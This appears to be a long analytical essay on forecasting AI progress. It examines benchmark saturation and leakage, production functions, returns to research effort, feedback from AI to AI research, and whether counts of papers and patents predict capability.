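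Leaked answers are another possibility, and FrontierMath has a partial safeguard against them. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it didn't (55%). Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch AI doesn't consider the difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved eight problems across two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were among those it had held back. These results show no sign of a leak for either model, but they aren't evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

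Errors in a test can instead make it seem to last longer. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, contains many tasks whose automatic checks reject correct solutions. Models can't reach 100% on such a test by giving correct answers, so their scores flatten even though their ability may still be improving.

More than one of these explanations can apply, and how quickly a benchmark saturated isn't enough to tell which ones do. Faster progress becomes more plausible when scores start rising faster on several unrelated tests at once, including older tests that haven't saturated and questions that developers have never seen.

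### How S-curves add up to a steady trend

Scores on individual benchmarks flatten, but a measure that combines many of them can keep rising steadily. Suppose models improve at a constant rate and researchers keep writing harder tests. The best score on each test follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 2 a year, so it takes about three years to go from 5% to 95%. The first test reaches 50% in year 1, the second in year 2, and so on. The combined measure is the sum of the best scores on all the tests, counting a perfect score as 1.

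| Year | Total if researchers keep adding tests | Total if they stop after five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.36 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 4.86 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 4.98 |
| 8 | 7.50 | 5.00 |

In the middle column, the total rises by one a year in an almost perfectly straight line, although each test's curve is S-shaped. Equal waves of research add up in the same way. The total in the last column levels off at five only because people stopped writing tests. The models are equally good in both columns and keep improving at the same rate.

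The slope also depends on how much harder researchers make each new test. The total rises by one a year because each test is harder than the last by one year of progress. If the gap were half a year of progress, the total would rise by two a year, even with models improving at the same rate. In general, if ability grows by g units a year and each new test is D units harder than the previous one, the total grows by about g/D a year. A steady trend could therefore mean steady progress, or faster progress offset by bigger jumps in difficulty.

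Douglas and Verstyuk's Aggregate State of the Art index rises both when scores improve and when new benchmarks are added, so it also depends on test writers. Extending such a trend assumes that people will keep producing tests at about the same pace and with similar steps in difficulty. That may become harder, since tests for the best models require questions that few experts can write or check.

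Researchers can also keep a trend going by testing a different ability. Barres and colleagues looked for benchmarks that include features of work inside organisations, such as needing approval or getting information from coworkers. They found these in only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 but in 33% of those from 2026, though part of that rise reflects which benchmarks public indices track. If tests of office work replace saturated tests of mathematics, a combined score may keep rising at the old rate, but it will no longer measure the same ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks of different difficulty on a common scale, also needs tests that the best models can't yet pass.

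## Linking research output to AI progress with a production function

A benchmark index measures how fast scores rise, but not why. To study what drives growth, economists use a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs such as workers and machines. For AI research, the inputs are people and computing power, and the output might be papers, patents or better models. If the formula holds, a forecaster can extrapolate each input separately and work out what would happen if one stopped growing.

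Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard form of production function called Cobb–Douglas:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more computing power raises output by 0.2%. Doubling computing power alone raises output by 15%, doubling the number of people alone raises it by 74%, and doubling both doubles it.

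### Where the exponents and inputs come from

Douglas and Verstyuk calculated the exponent of 0.2 from US accounts for 2017, not from data on AI. That year, the research and development industry spent about 80% of the value it added on pay. In a competitive market, firms that choose the best mix of inputs spend on each one in proportion to its elasticity, so labour gets an exponent of 0.8 and computers get the remaining 0.2. Douglas and Verstyuk note that 0.2 could be too high, because the remainder may also reflect other inputs such as energy.

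The exponent for computing comes from a much broader industry and may be too low for today's leading AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was spent on computing, its exponent would be about 0.67. Computing power that doubles every two years would then double research output every three years, even with a fixed number of researchers. Training costs don't cover all research, but the example shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of exponent.

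To measure computing power, Douglas and Verstyuk divided yearly US investment in computers by the price of computing power, then added up the results and subtracted depreciation. Nearly all the growth in this measure came from falling prices. For labour, they used the number of US computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both measures are far broader than AI, which is not a problem if AI's share of each stayed constant. They also cover only the United States, while the papers and benchmark results come from all over the world.

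### How the benchmark index works

The Aggregate State of the Art index combines 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code. Only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more results. Whenever a model sets a new record, the index takes the percentage improvement over the old one. It averages the day's improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results, and then calculates its own growth for the day:

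growth = average improvement × (benchmarks improved that day) / (benchmarks added in the past year)

Suppose two records rise on the same day, one from 80% to 84% on a benchmark with 30 results and the other from 50% to 55% on a benchmark with 10. The relative improvements are 5% and 10%, and their average, weighted by number of results, is 6.25%. If researchers added 1,000 benchmarks in the past year, the index grows by 6.25% × 2/1,000, or 0.0125%, that day.

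Two features of the formula make the index's doubling time hard to interpret. First, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as a 1% improvement, but the same result counts as a 50% improvement if the website lists the error rate, which falls from 2% to 1%. Second, Douglas and Verstyuk intend new benchmarks to raise the index, but in the printed formula new benchmarks increase the denominator. If researchers had added 500 benchmarks instead of 1,000, the same two records would have raised the index twice as much.

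### What the formula predicts

In a Cobb–Douglas formula, growth rates add up:

growth of Y = growth of A + 0.2 × growth of K + 0.8 × growth of L

Douglas and Verstyuk explain the ten-year doubling time of papers and patents by dividing the two-year doubling time of computing power by 0.2. This calculation is correct only if the number of researchers and their productivity stay constant. The table assumes constant productivity and uses continuous growth rates.

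| Computing power doubles every | Researchers grow by | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% a year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 3% a year | 7.4 years |
| 4 years | 3% a year | 11.8 years |
| Never | 3% a year | 29 years |
| 6 months | 0% a year | 2.5 years |

The number of computer scientists grew faster than the American workforce as a whole. With labour growing 3% a year, productivity would have to fall by about 2.4% a year to bring the doubling time back to ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk report that papers and patents were mostly above the formula's predictions in the early decades and usually below them in the last decade. A formula that predicts too much growth would produce this pattern.

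The benchmark index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the formula predicts when computing power doubles every two years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing power has grown. They cite the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which rose from 3% of US investment in computers in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's share also grew sixfold over the same period, that would add 3 percentage points a year to output growth. With a fixed number of researchers, output would then double every seven years instead of ten, which is still too slow to match the index.

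The compute used to train milestone models gives a better match, since it doubles every six months, which implies that output doubles every 2.5 years. But the same growth in compute makes the formula fit papers worse. An error in AI's share of labour would matter even more, because labour's exponent is four times as large as compute's.

### How much the fits show

Douglas and Verstyuk compared the formula with six measures of output.

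| Output | R-squared | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess ratings | 0.79 | 22 |
| Benchmark index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | 0.66 | 12 |

They fitted only the average level of A for each measure, so the predicted growth comes entirely from the inputs. That makes the test harder to pass than an ordinary curve fit. Still, these values leave room for large errors in the growth rate. If the data and the prediction were both perfectly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, R-squared would be

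R² = 1 − (1 − predicted growth / actual growth)²

A formula that predicted the benchmark index would grow at only 48% of its actual rate would have an R-squared of 0.73. A prediction that papers double every 7.4 years, when they double every ten, would have an R-squared of 0.88. Real data also scatter around the trend, so the errors in growth are probably smaller, but R-squared can't show how much smaller.

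The table contains fewer independent observations than it appears to. Errors persist from year to year, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge, and the image and language results also come largely from the website behind the index. The only alternative they mention is output that doubles every two years, which is easy to outperform. A plain exponential with a fitted growth rate would be a harder comparison.

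Some of the measures also don't suit the formula. An accuracy that starts at 70% can never double, while the number of papers can double many times. Chess ratings are already logarithms. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, so dividing a rating by 400 gives a base-10 logarithm, but Douglas and Verstyuk use natural logarithms for papers and patents. On their scale, chess strength doubles every 277 points, while the odds of winning double every 120. Either unit is defensible, but a formula with a fixed growth rate can't match both.

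Douglas and Verstyuk find further support in neural scaling laws, whose exponents are close to 0.2. Those laws don't describe a whole field, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Douglas and Verstyuk also cite an exponent of 0.6 for some models that learn by trial and error.

A more basic difficulty is that papers per year is a rate, while a record score accumulates past improvements. If a fixed group of researchers makes improvements steadily, the number of papers per year can stay flat while the record keeps rising. A production function used to predict the record should therefore have the improvement in each period as its output.

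### The ideas production function

Economists who study innovation use a formula of that kind, called the ideas production function:

dA/dt = c · A^φ · L^λ

In this formula, A is the level of technology, not productivity as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, and L is research effort. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the compute. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. With a fixed number of researchers, the formula becomes the recombination equation, and growth is exponential only if φ is 1.

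If φ is below 1, steady exponential progress requires ever more research effort. Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(φ−1) · L^λ. For that rate to stay constant, growth in L has to offset the drag from a rising A, which gives

growth of A / growth of L = λ / (1 − φ) = r

The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort.

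*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that φ is below 1. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher has fallen by about 94%. It also found declines across the other industries, products and firms it studied.

Research productivity can fall even when r is high. If research effort on chips grew 18-fold in 40 to 45 years, it grew at a continuous rate of 6% to 7% a year, while chip density grew at about 35%. That puts r at about 5, meaning each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, even though every doubling of density was harder than the last.

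### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much of the rise in capability came from more compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so any error in the compute figures also affects the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Most of the estimates in the table come from the review by Cunningham and colleagues. The last comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and concerns the cost of running a model, not training one. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

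| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining, overall | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 7 months |

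All but one of these doubling times are under a year, while computer science papers on arXiv took about four years to double after 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would have risen about 90-fold while the number of papers doubled. The number of papers is therefore a poor direct measure of algorithmic progress, but it could still be a useful measure of research effort.

### Returns to AI research

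To estimate r for AI, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of different people who had published papers in a field, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Tadepalli instead divides growth in efficiency by growth in staff at leading AI companies. On a logarithmic scale, the two rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. He compares this with estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues. The ranges in the table don't all have the same confidence level.

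| Field | Estimate by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

A forecaster could use r to turn a count of authors into a forecast of algorithmic progress. If the number of authors doubles five times, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(5r). This factor is 18 with the chess estimate of r and 700 with the central estimate for language models. The range for language models alone runs from about 41 to 68,000, so even a perfect forecast of the number of authors would leave future algorithmic efficiency highly uncertain.

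Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly while researchers collected the data, so r would be too high if some of the apparent improvement in software depended on bigger computers. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. Author counts are another problem because they depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Estimates will become less reliable if AI tools help people publish more papers without doing more research.

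### Feedback from AI to AI research

So far research effort has meant people, but AI systems now do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human researchers. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

- Returns to research, r, are about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year.
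- The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so a tenfold gain adds about 15 points.
- The third number, x, is the proportional increase in research effort when AI systems improve by one point on the index.

Progress accelerates if 1 × 6.5 × x is above 1, so x has to exceed about 0.15. This means each extra point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

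To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Those models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool and the productivity benefit was unclear. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the increase per point to keep growing.

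The conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The reported 9% would then be enough for acceleration. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

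Tadepalli argues that a single r isn't enough, because the returns on efficiency and capability both have to exceed 1. AI's contribution to research can grow through efficiency, which lets companies run more copies on the same computers, or through capability, which lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. If AI still can't do some essential tasks, the people who do them will slow the rest of the research, even with more copies running. If AI can do nearly everything but the number of copies is fixed, diminishing returns will slow progress.

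Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table, and his estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

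The capability estimate may be too high. It comes from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Together these imply that AI takes over about 92% of the remaining human-only work each year. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The remaining share therefore fell from 99% to 74%, less than a third of the rate that Tadepalli's figures imply.

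With that slower rate, his formula gives capability returns of about 0.96 instead of 3.45. Five months of data from one company are too little to replace his estimate, and Anthropic measures automation differently than he does. But the data cast doubt on his conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

### If an input changes

If the number of researchers stops growing, Douglas and Verstyuk's formula predicts only a modest slowdown, with output doubling every ten years instead of every 7.4. The ideas production function predicts a much sharper one. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, so that r = 1, efficiency that now triples each year would instead grow linearly. The next doubling would take 11 months and the one after that 22. After five years efficiency would be 6.5 times today's level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling each year.

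In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, halving the growth rate of computing power lengthens the doubling time from 7.4 years to 11.8. The simplest ideas production function doesn't include compute, so the same slowdown wouldn't change how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Capability would still grow more slowly, because it depends on training compute as well as algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. On their figures, that adds about 10 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index and algorithms add about 7, so progress would slow by more than half if training compute stopped growing. It could slow further, since some algorithms work well only at large scale. In the most extreme version of their model, capability eventually stops rising. However, researchers may have developed algorithms that depend on scale because they expected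 more compute, and might find others if it stopped growing. Experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a shortage of compute could also slow the search for better algorithms.

If AI does all the research, L in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula might grow as fast as computing power. Output would then double every two years, without accelerating, because the formula has no feedback from output to inputs. In the ideas production function, better algorithms let companies run more or better AI researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

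Chan and colleagues use average values from Ho and Whitfill in an example, with λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01. Each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With the chess estimate of 0.83 and φ = 0, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last. In either case, the number of human authors would no longer measure research effort.

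## Checking whether more output has meant more capability

A production function relates research effort to progress, but a forecaster who has only a count of papers or patents needs to know whether that count predicts later capability. Economists call a measure that does this a leading indicator. Building permits, for example, tend to rise before construction does.

### What a leading indicator has to do

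A count of AI research would have to pass three tests:

- **Timing.** The count changes before capability does, by long enough to be useful.
- **Added information.** The count still improves the forecast once the forecaster knows how much compute developers are using.
- **Constant meaning.** One more paper represents about as much research at the end of the series as at the beginning.

A high correlation between papers and capability isn't enough. If two series each grow at a constant rate, their logarithms have a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither has any effect on the other. Yearly changes are a better basis for a test:

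ΔC(t) = a + b·ΔC(t − 1) + c·ΔK(t − 1) + d·ΔN(t − 1) + e(t)

ΔC is the change in a capability measure, ΔK the change in the logarithm of training compute, ΔN the change in the logarithm of the number of papers, and e the error. The paper count passes the tests of timing and added information if d is clearly above zero and the equation forecasts held-out years better with the paper count than without it. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it only shows that one series helps to predict another.

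*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses Granger tests to compare countries' AI publication output. It finds, for example, that past values of the American share of AI publications improve forecasts of China's share. No published study appears to have run such a test between the number of AI papers and what AI systems can do. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed how to choose indicators and evaluate their signal as open research questions.

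The test would be hard to run well because ten years of data give nine yearly changes and, with the lag, only eight usable observations to estimate four coefficients. If compute and papers both grew at nearly constant rates, their yearly changes would also vary too little to separate c from d.

### The nearest test, on patents

Researchers have come closer to checking this link in other technologies, using patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes a study by Benson and Magee of how fast performance improved in 28 technologies. Citations to each technology's patents and the patents' publication years together accounted for 76% of the variation in the rate of improvement.

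*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports a comparison of several patent measures as predictors of improvement rates across 30 technologies. The best predictor by far was whether a technology's patents cite patents that are central to the US patent citation network. This measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounted for about 64% of the variation.

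These results are encouraging for patent data, but much less so for a simple count, because a technology can have thousands of patents that cite nothing central. The studies also compare different technologies, and show that those with well-connected patents tend to improve faster. But a forecaster of AI needs to know whether a rise in AI patents this year means faster progress in a few years.

### What happens when a field gets large

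Progress may grow more slowly than the number of papers, because nobody can read them all. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on well-known papers to make sense of new ones, and that when new ideas arrive too fast, they crowd each other out before any can spread.

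Citations concentrate as fields grow. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, and the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

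Chu and Evans also measured disruptiveness, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it refers to. The percentages in the table come from their fitted curves, and the numbers of papers follow from multiplication.

| Papers in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the top 5% for disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
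| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

The shares fall steeply, but the numbers still rise. When a field grows from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the number of highly disruptive papers rises by about two thirds, or 17% for each doubling of the field. These figures don't show that large fields stop producing new ideas, but a forecaster who assumed that important work grows as fast as the paper count would be far too optimistic.

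Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest fields that Chu and Evans plotted, so the pattern ought to be relevant to it. The explanation is less certain. One possibility they consider in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* is that fields mature. A small field tries various approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more researchers and citations. They found that field size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

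That alternative is a serious possibility for AI. If most researchers build on the same successful kind of model, citations will concentrate on a few papers while the models improve quickly. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* found that a small number of concepts account for a growing share of the links between topics in AI papers. The paper suggests that researchers were focusing on a few methods, such as deep learning, or had started to use more consistent terminology. Neither explanation would mean that AI systems had stopped improving.

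### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. If they are right, a paper today represents less new knowledge than a paper once did, so paper counts from distant years don't measure the same thing.

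Their measure, the CD index, looks at papers published after the one it scores:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 12, B = 8 and R = 20 scores 0.1.

Suppose the database has lost that paper's list of references. No later paper can then be counted as citing those references, so B and R are zero, all 20 papers that cite it count towards F, and it scores the maximum of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score in the original data, which a bug in plotting software had hidden from the charts. They checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents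 recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

Such records became rarer as databases improved, which lowers the average score even if science hasn't changed. If all other papers averaged zero and the share of these records fell from 10% to 2%, the average would fall by 0.08. When Holst and colleagues removed papers and patents with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

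Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains after the critics' own adjustment, which adds a separate term for papers with no references. With that term included, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was non-research material such as editorials, obituaries and children's books.

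Web of Science, the main source for the original study, is not openly available, so the critics relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database. Web of Science also included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, and it recorded the references properly for 45 of those. This suggests that missing references are a bigger problem in the critics' data than in the original data, though it doesn't explain the papers with a score of 1 in Web of Science.

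*Nature* published the critics' comment and a reply on the same day in August 2026, and each side's university issued a press release supporting its own researcher. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, Park's business school, says that the decline remains large. The critics' final title, which says that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, is milder than either press release.

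Other researchers object to the index itself. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, weighted it to account for the growth in publications and found that disruption had stayed close to neutral for fifty years and risen modestly since 2000. The Economist describes a similar argument by Petersen and colleagues, who think average scores should fall simply because there is more work to cite.

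On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the five people who compiled the list, and many of the studies use the same index or a close variant, so they could share its faults. The studies that don't use citations, such as those that analyse the text of patents, are better evidence of a decline.

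The general decline has limited bearing on AI because the disputed series stop around 2010, before most AI papers were published. Wu and colleagues list one study in which AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. A forecaster has no good reason to discount every recent AI paper because of a trend across science, but also can't assume that papers and patents have kept the same value.

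### Papers that follow the models

Some AI papers can only follow a gain in capability, because they study it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. None of these evaluations could have started before the model being tested existed.

The median paper also tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. If the index rises by about 17 points a year, as the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply, the median gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress. Delay explains only part of the gap, because researchers sometimes chose a cheaper model when a better one from the same family was available.

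The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give the date of the evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or two and a half months at the same pace. If the estimated dates tend to be too late, the main figure overstates how outdated the models were.

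Papers evaluating existing models could make a simple timing test misleading. Developers release new models every few months, so a wave of papers about one model often appears shortly before the next model is released. The number of papers would then seem to predict the next gain in capability, even though the previous model prompted them. Leaving evaluation papers out of the count would reduce this problem.

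Counts also leave out work that companies keep to themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models. Wu and colleagues' study in the inventory followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that more of them were moving from universities to industry, and that those who moved published less disruptive and less cited work afterwards. Their research may have become less original, or their employers may not have let them publish the best of it. In the second case, capability could rise while the published record got thinner.

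### More papers per author

AI systems now help to write the papers that forecasters count. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and language-model rewrites of them. They counted an author as an adopter of language models from the first paper the detector flagged, and compared adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters.

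Adopters submitted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology), and 59.8% more on SSRN (social sciences). The increase was largest, up to 89.3%, for authors who probably weren't native English speakers.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models caused the increase. The detector can flag a paper only after an author submits it, so the apparent date of adoption may coincide with the start of a productive period. They also left out the core AI fields to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research, so applying the 36.2% to AI papers is a guess.

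If the guess is right and half of all authors adopt the tools, the total number of papers rises by about 18%. That matches the average annual growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2025. Spread over two years, the increase would lift growth from 18% to 28% a year, and growth would drop back once everyone who wanted the tools had them. A forecaster who fitted an exponential to those two years would mistake a one-off increase for a faster trend.

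The extra papers may also be harder to judge. More complex prose went with a higher chance of passing peer review in papers written without a language model, but a lower chance in papers written with one. Editors and readers can no longer use polished writing as a sign of careful work.

Newer data suggest that something changed in 2026. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv submissions in the first eight months of the year were 26.8% higher than in the same months of 2025. Entries in the mathematics archive, including cross-lists, rose by 33.5%.

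A weighted mix of 18 other archives that had tracked mathematics closely through 2025 shows how unusual mathematics was in 2026. In each of the previous four years, the mix was within 2% of the actual number for mathematics, but in 2026 mathematics was 11.9% above it. Individual authors were also posting more often, with the share who submitted at least five papers in eight months rising from 2.45% to 3.80%.

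The 11.9% measures only how much more mathematics grew than the other 18 archives. Researchers in those archives use AI too, so it isn't an estimate of AI's total effect. Nee and colleagues think AI tools became good enough for routine use in mathematics, where people can often check the results. The timing fits this explanation, but the statistical evidence is modest. Mathematics stood out most among the 15 archives in the final comparison, which would happen by chance one time in 15.

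The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who writes the newsletter paulgp, is more sceptical. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, he compares yearly growth rates before and after 2024.

| Source | 2022–2024 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics on arXiv | 14% | 19% |
| Statistics on arXiv | 9% | 14% |
| Machine learning on arXiv | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research working papers | 5% | 9% |

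Growth sped up a little in three of the four, but not in machine learning, where he had expected the biggest jump. He warns that counting papers by when they were last updated, instead of when they first appeared, creates a false surge. A paper from 2021 that its authors revised in 2026 would count as a 2026 paper.

His results are partly compatible with those of Nee and colleagues. A two-year average can hide a late jump, since a field that grew 10% in one year and 27% in the next would average 18%. But he describes the growth in machine learning as steady since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden surge of AI-written papers in that field. The increase in mathematics is better established, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that papers about AI followed the same pattern. arXiv's stricter rule for reviews and position papers may also have held their number down.

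### What one more artefact is worth

Coding activity can grow much faster than the number of finished products. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release would involve about twice as much recorded activity as before. Measured growth in output can therefore depend heavily on whether one counts code changes, releases or downloads.

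A count can also grow because somebody spent more on computers. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) claims that the number of new model designs an automated system discovers rises linearly with the compute it uses. If so, the count adds no information for anyone who already knows the compute. Capability also needn't rise in proportion to the number of designs. Doubling the compute would double the number of designs, but neural scaling laws suggest that doubling training compute lowers a model's excess error only slightly.

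In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). arXiv's mathematics archive received about 5,900 entries a month in the first eight months of 2026, so if all 722 had gone there in one month, they would have raised that month's total by about 12%. A single system would then have caused an increase about as large as the anomaly that Nee and colleagues found over eight months.

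The manuscripts may well be strong evidence of what that model can do, but that depends on which problems it solved and whether the proofs are correct. The number of manuscripts, 722, depends partly on how long OpenAI ran the model and how it divided the results into papers. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. People still have to check these results, and Mathlib's review queue shows how quickly checking can fall behind.

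### Forecasting what researchers will study next

Publication data predict some things very well. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* built a network of 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. It then tested ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs would appear together in a paper one, three or five years later.

The standard score for this task is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that later became linked above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best methods reached 93%, and more than 99.5% for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. These forecasts were checked against later data, and they are far more specific than a growth curve for the total number of papers.

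The share of predictions that come true can be far below the 93% score, because only 1–3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose that 2% do and that the scores of linked and unlinked pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread. Using a cut-off that catches half of the real links, about 36% of the predictions would then be right, which is 18 times the rate for pairs picked at random.

The forecasts work largely because popular topics stay popular. The most successful methods used measures such as how many other concepts each concept was already linked to and how that number had changed. Two popular concepts are likely to appear together in a paper eventually, whether or not combining them is a good idea.

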